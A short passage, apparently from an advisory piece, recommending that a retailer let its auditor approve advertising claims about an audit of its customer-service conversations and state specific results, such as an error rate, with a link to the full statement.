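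The retailer should also let the auditor approve any sentence in its advertising that mentions the audit. If the home page said only "Independently audited", it would invite the criticism that HireVue received. Customers can better judge a specific result, such as "An outside auditor graded 600 conversations about returns in November 2026 and found errors in 3%", with a link to the full statement.
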